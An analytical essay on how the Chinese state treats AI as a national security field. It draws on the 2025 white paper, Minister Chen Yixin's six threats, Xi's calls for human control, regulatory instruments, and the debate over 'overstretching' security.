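An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to one of China's main security statutes. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk assessment and safety supervision. This gives the supervision system a basis in law, but Concordia AI reads the article as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. It also sees the amendment as part of a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

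The history of the general AI law fits that view. According to The Economist, a bill planned for 2024 "quietly fell off" the government's agenda because ministries disagreed. That account is slightly oversimplified, since the State Council's work plan of May 2024 still listed the law as "under preparation", according to Concordia AI. In July an official of the legislature indicated that it would move gradually, relying on existing rules and minor legislation. In January 2025 the Party's annual conference on law enforcement called for legislation to fill gaps in fields including AI, and Xi repeated the call for laws in April. In October 2026 Concordia AI was still writing about drafts by experts.

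*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers an explanation for the delay. It argues that since 2017 Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders judge the country's technology and economy. In 2025 the emphasis was on growth. That August the State Council told almost every industry to adopt AI faster, in opinions on an "AI+" initiative that runs to 2035. A broad new law would have placed duties on companies in those industries.

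The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, covers both aims. The Central Committee's proposals for the plan, from October 2025, describe AI as an engine of growth that needs better laws and ethical rules. They also list it with networks, data, biology and space among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capabilities. The proposals confirm AI as a field of national security with more authority than Chen Wenqing's 2022 article, but they don't make any particular agency responsible for supervising it. The plan's full outline followed in March 2026.

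The 2021 National Security Strategy, which named AI security, ran only to 2025. The *100 Questions* told officials to keep adjusting the national security strategy and to write strategic plans for individual fields. Any later orders on AI security may therefore be in documents the Party keeps secret, as it has the 2021 strategy.

### How much of a system exists?

China has a working approval regime for public generative AI services, but only the outline of a system for the larger hazards in item 51. The approval regime dates from interim measures of July 2023, which require developers of public chatbots and image generators to register them with the government. According to Concordia AI, the company tests its model against a bank of questions, the regulator gets access before release, and both the provincial and the national office must approve. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had passed.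 Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and says it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

| Instrument | Date | Who must act? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | Companies with public services | Binding |
| Third Plenum clause | July 2024 | Party and state bodies | Binding on officials |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | Developers, providers and users | Voluntary |
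| National emergency response plan | February 2025 | All levels of government | Binding on officials |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | AI services and online platforms | Binding |
| TC260 emergency guide | September 2025 | Generative AI services | Voluntary |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | The state | Binding, but no new duties for developers |

The binding rules for companies in the table cover services that the public uses and the content those services produce. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would face little beyond voluntary standards. China Media Project also found in 2024 that companies often ignored the binding 2022 requirement to watermark AI-generated video, and that the authorities seemed to tolerate this. The AI export controls that China introduced in 2026 deal with what leaves the country,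 and Concordia AI did not expect them to stop Chinese companies from releasing models that anyone can download.

No single body supervises AI. The Cyberspace Administration comes closest because it approves public AI services and oversees TC260, but the industry and science ministries have their own interests. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2026) that defences for AI were still exploratory and that traditional management mechanisms were hard to adapt to it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was still calling for a supervision platform.

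## Which dangers from AI does the Chinese state treat as national security threats?

Chinese officials write in most detail about people using AI against China, whether to spread political rumours, break into networks, steal secrets or fight wars. They also treat dependence on foreign AI technology as a threat. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always stay under human control, but officials have written much less about how that control might fail. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did not include loss of control among the six threats he set out that September.

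### AI in the white paper of May 2025

The State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* on 12 May 2025. The white paper mentions AI in six passages across the first five of its six chapters. It describes AI as a source of danger in some passages and as something China needs more of in others.

The first chapter, on the state of the world, calls AI, quantum technology and biotechnology "double-edged". The government expects them to bring unpredictable risks to every country's national security and social stability, and perhaps to reshape international security, but it doesn't name specific risks.

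The white paper's second chapter lists the same twenty fields, in the same order, that Chen Wenqing, Chen Yixin's predecessor as minister, had published in April 2022. Publication in the white paper gave the list the government's authority.

AI appears twice in the third chapter. In the passage on scientific self-reliance, the danger is that China might have too little AI. The government describes early investment in AI and quantum information, and a national effort to master high-end chips, industrial software and other "stranglehold" technologies (*kabozi*), which foreigners could cut off.

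The other passage covers "emerging fields", which the government calls a new frontier for national security. Innovation in these fields has outpaced governance, creating problems of security, social order and ethics. In one heading, the government promises stronger barriers for networks, data and AI. The official translators rendered *anquan* as "safety and security" for AI. In the English text, China "has established" a regulatory and assessment system for AI, but the Chinese verb, *goujian*, means "build" and can describe unfinished work, which is closer to the facts. The system's name also repeats wording from the State Council's 2017 plan. For data security, by contrast, the government can cite a law and six specific mechanisms, including security reviews and export controls.

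The fourth chapter promises faster legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles. It also mentions how new technology affects employment and the balance between capital and labour, which the government treats as matters of social stability.

The fifth chapter treats AI as a subject for diplomacy. It presents the Global Security Initiative, Xi's programme for international security, as the worldwide counterpart of the holistic concept. On AI, the government asks countries to open up instead of putting up barriers, and cites China's Global AI Governance Initiative and a UN resolution, which China promoted, on helping countries build AI capacity. The government objects to exclusion from the technology and does not mention dangerous models.

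The final chapter, on reform, does not mention AI, but several of its plans would cover it. The government wants more security legislation for emerging fields, better early warning, and wider use of new technologies in national security work.

### Chen Yixin's six threats

Chen Yixin was far more specific in an article published on 13 September 2026 in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. He begins with Xi's guidance on AI, translated in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). The first two points are that AI is a "strategic industry" and that China should mobilise the whole country to develop it. The threats come later, and the finance portal JRJ reprinted them in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

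By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Chen puts the political dangers first. He accuses "hostile forces" of using deepfakes, machine-made posts and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk. He calls this opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. He is concerned here with people misusing AI, and does not mention the risk of a chatbot giving politically unacceptable answers on its own, which China's approval tests are meant to detect.

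Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks have entered a new stage in which AI fights AI. He says some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk, chain them together and carry out complex intrusions automatically. Attackers now need less skill and money, and he sees serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

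The third threat is espionage. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, and careless Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen also warns that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions held by open-source AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's device. One such agent, nicknamed "Lobster", became very popular in China in early 2026.

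He also writes that certain countries withhold technology and use their lead in theory, models and computing power to hold others back. Their methods include trade blacklists, technology controls, control of industry standards and closed-source products, and they justify these measures on national security grounds.

Chen's fifth concern, that law and ethics cannot keep up with AI, is the closest he comes to describing AI causing harm without an enemy's involvement. Opaque algorithms and "poisoned" training data may amplify social bias, and it is hard to establish who is responsible for automated decisions.

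The last threat is warfare. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where armed forces used AI to combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. He argues that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield. This is both a warning about rival armies and an argument for China to develop the same capability.

All six threats fall under older fields of national security: politics, cyberspace, data, science and technology, society, and the military. In Chen's account, AI mostly worsens existing dangers and has little content as a separate field. This may be why he includes coordination between departments among his remedies.

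According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Minister of State Security Chen Yixin also wants stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. He recommends more research on AI's basic principles and on chips and software. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) links Chen's article to the 15th Five-Year Plan, whose security reforms he wants officials to carry out in full.

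Neither the six threats nor the proposals that China Daily reports include humans losing control of AI. Chen's ministry hunts spies and political enemies, so he was always likely to stress human adversaries. The omission is good evidence of the ministry's priorities, but weaker evidence of the whole leadership's.

### Xi on human control

Xi had raised the subject two months earlier, on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that made four proposals for global governance. One was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), quotes his call for AI to stay "always under human control" and be a "trusted tool" for humanity. He argued that as the technology advances, governments must improve their measures against loss of control (*shikong*) in good time. He also repeated the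 requests he had made to the Politburo in April 2025.

*Shikong* can describe a machine that no longer obeys people or a situation that is out of control. Xinhua's commentary could be using it in either sense. It mentions machines that begin to "think autonomously", but the harms it then lists are biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data. The phrase "always under human control" is harder to interpret as referring to data misuse, because it concerns the relation between people and the AI system itself.

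On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration told a press conference that AI posed five main security risks. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists "loss of control", agents, permissions and explainability among its keywords. These suggest that the regulator's account of AI risk was closer to Xi's than Chen's was, though keywords are weak evidence of what an official stressed.

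China used the same language with the United States. Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, and they discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. China said the November talks concluded that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

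The table compares the dangers that each source links to AI by name.

| Danger | White paper, May 2025 | Xi, July 2026, as quoted by Xinhua | Chen Yixin's six threats, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political rumours | No | Only as "misuse" in general | Yes, first |
| Cyberattack | No | Only as "misuse" in general | Yes |
| Espionage and data leaks | No | No | Yes |
| Foreign technology restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
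| Law lagging behind technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on employment | Yes | No | No |
| Warfare | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of human control | No | Yes | No |

### Party rule, severe risks or foreign dependence?

Sacha Halter argues in the French journal *Le Grand Continent* that the chief concern is Party rule. The white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* strongly supports this view. It says that the state plans security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, and must stop non-political risks from becoming political ones. This applies to AI, which is one of the twenty fields. Chen's ranking of the threats agrees with the white paper.

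But almost any failure could become political under this doctrine. If an AI system caused a long power cut, people might blame the Party, and officials could call it a threat to political security. Because this reading fits every possible danger, it cannot show which ones the leadership expects. It helps explain why political security comes first, but is less helpful in explaining Chen's concern with infrastructure or the battlefield, where any government would see a threat.

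Other analysts, quoted by the news agency AFP in September 2026, think the state now also treats severe risks from advanced AI as national security threats. Their view fits what Concordia AI and Carnegie's researchers found in the Third Plenum decision and the later safety frameworks. Xi's Shanghai speech is the best evidence, because he spoke of human control himself. In June 2026 a *People's Daily* essay, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), called AI a "key variable" for national security and supported this with Xi's words from 2018. By 1 December another essay in the paper, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), was quoting his July call for AI to be safe and controllable, a shorter version of the phrase for domestic readers.

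Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing go further than the officials. In March 2026 its Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection on misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, including a chapter on terrorists who obtain highly capable language models. A second collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), opens with an essay by Xiao Qian that presents AI safety as an area where China and the United States should cooperate. Since 2019 the centre has held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Its scholars know the foreign debate well, but their work does not bind the government.

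The main objection is that Xi was addressing a foreign audience, and talking to it about human control commits him to little. China's binding rules for companies still mostly concern AI services offered to the public and the content of those services. Two months after Xi had raised loss of control, the security minister did not mention it, which also suggests that it was not yet a standard part of security work. The leadership therefore considers severe risks, but gives them less weight than Xi's speech alone would suggest.

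Third, Beijing may worry most about depending on foreign technology. In the Chinese text of its white paper, the government admits that others still control some of China's key core technologies. The official English version omits this sentence, though Erickson (2025) includes it in a rough translation in *New White Paper*. The omission suggests that officials found the admission sensitive. Xi stressed self-reliance at the Politburo's AI session in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), Chen Yixin called for greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions. The fourth of his six threats and his proposals on chips also address this subject.

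Concern about dependence on foreign technology explains why the state pushes AI development so hard, but not why it built a system to supervise AI. A country worried only about falling behind would have little reason to test its own chatbots or plan for AI emergencies. The white paper also treats the two problems separately, placing self-reliance under economic development and AI supervision under emerging fields.

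The evidence best fits a combination of concerns in which party rule determines the order of priorities and fear of foreign dependence limits how far regulators may slow the industry. Within those bounds, officials worry mainly about hostile people using powerful AI tools, though since 2025 they have paid more attention to AI that people might fail to control. Political security has the highest formal rank and foreign dependence has the most consistent support across the three sources in the table, but neither fact makes the other dangers a pretext.

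### Does Beijing overstretch national security itself?

The Chinese government lists twenty fields of national security and accuses other countries of "overstretching" the concept (*anquan fanhua*) by using security as a pretext to restrict trade or technology. In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to oppose this practice in AI, and to oppose any country that puts its own security above that of others. Critics can fairly question whether China should make this complaint when it counts culture, the deep sea and AI as security matters itself.

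The government anticipated the charge in the white paper, arguing that "comprehensive security" protects the country's survival and sustainable development, and is neither overstretching nor a search for absolute security. The Chinese preface describes the security that China seeks as "relative", which supports this argument, but the English version uses "dynamic" instead. The government also maintains that its investment reviews, data rules and counter-espionage law apply only to conduct that harms legitimate Chinese interests, and leave normal business and academic exchange alone. By contrast, it accuses "certain countries" of waging trade and technology wars in the name of security.

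This answer is partly right. A government can list a field as a national security concern to give its own officials tasks, without restricting anyone abroad. Food security leads to grain reserves, for example, and AI security can lead to safety tests and emergency plans. So China can keep a long list of security fields and still consistently object to American limits on chip sales.

The answer fails when the state uses the list to justify its own restrictions. The white paper gives no test for distinguishing legitimate measures from those that stretch national security too far. China reviews foreign investment that affects or "may affect" national security, a standard about as broad as any it criticises, and in 2026 it introduced export controls on AI. Washington also describes its chip controls as narrow measures against a real danger. In a single article, Chen Yixin condemns technology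 controls adopted in the name of national security and recommends stronger security reviews for China.
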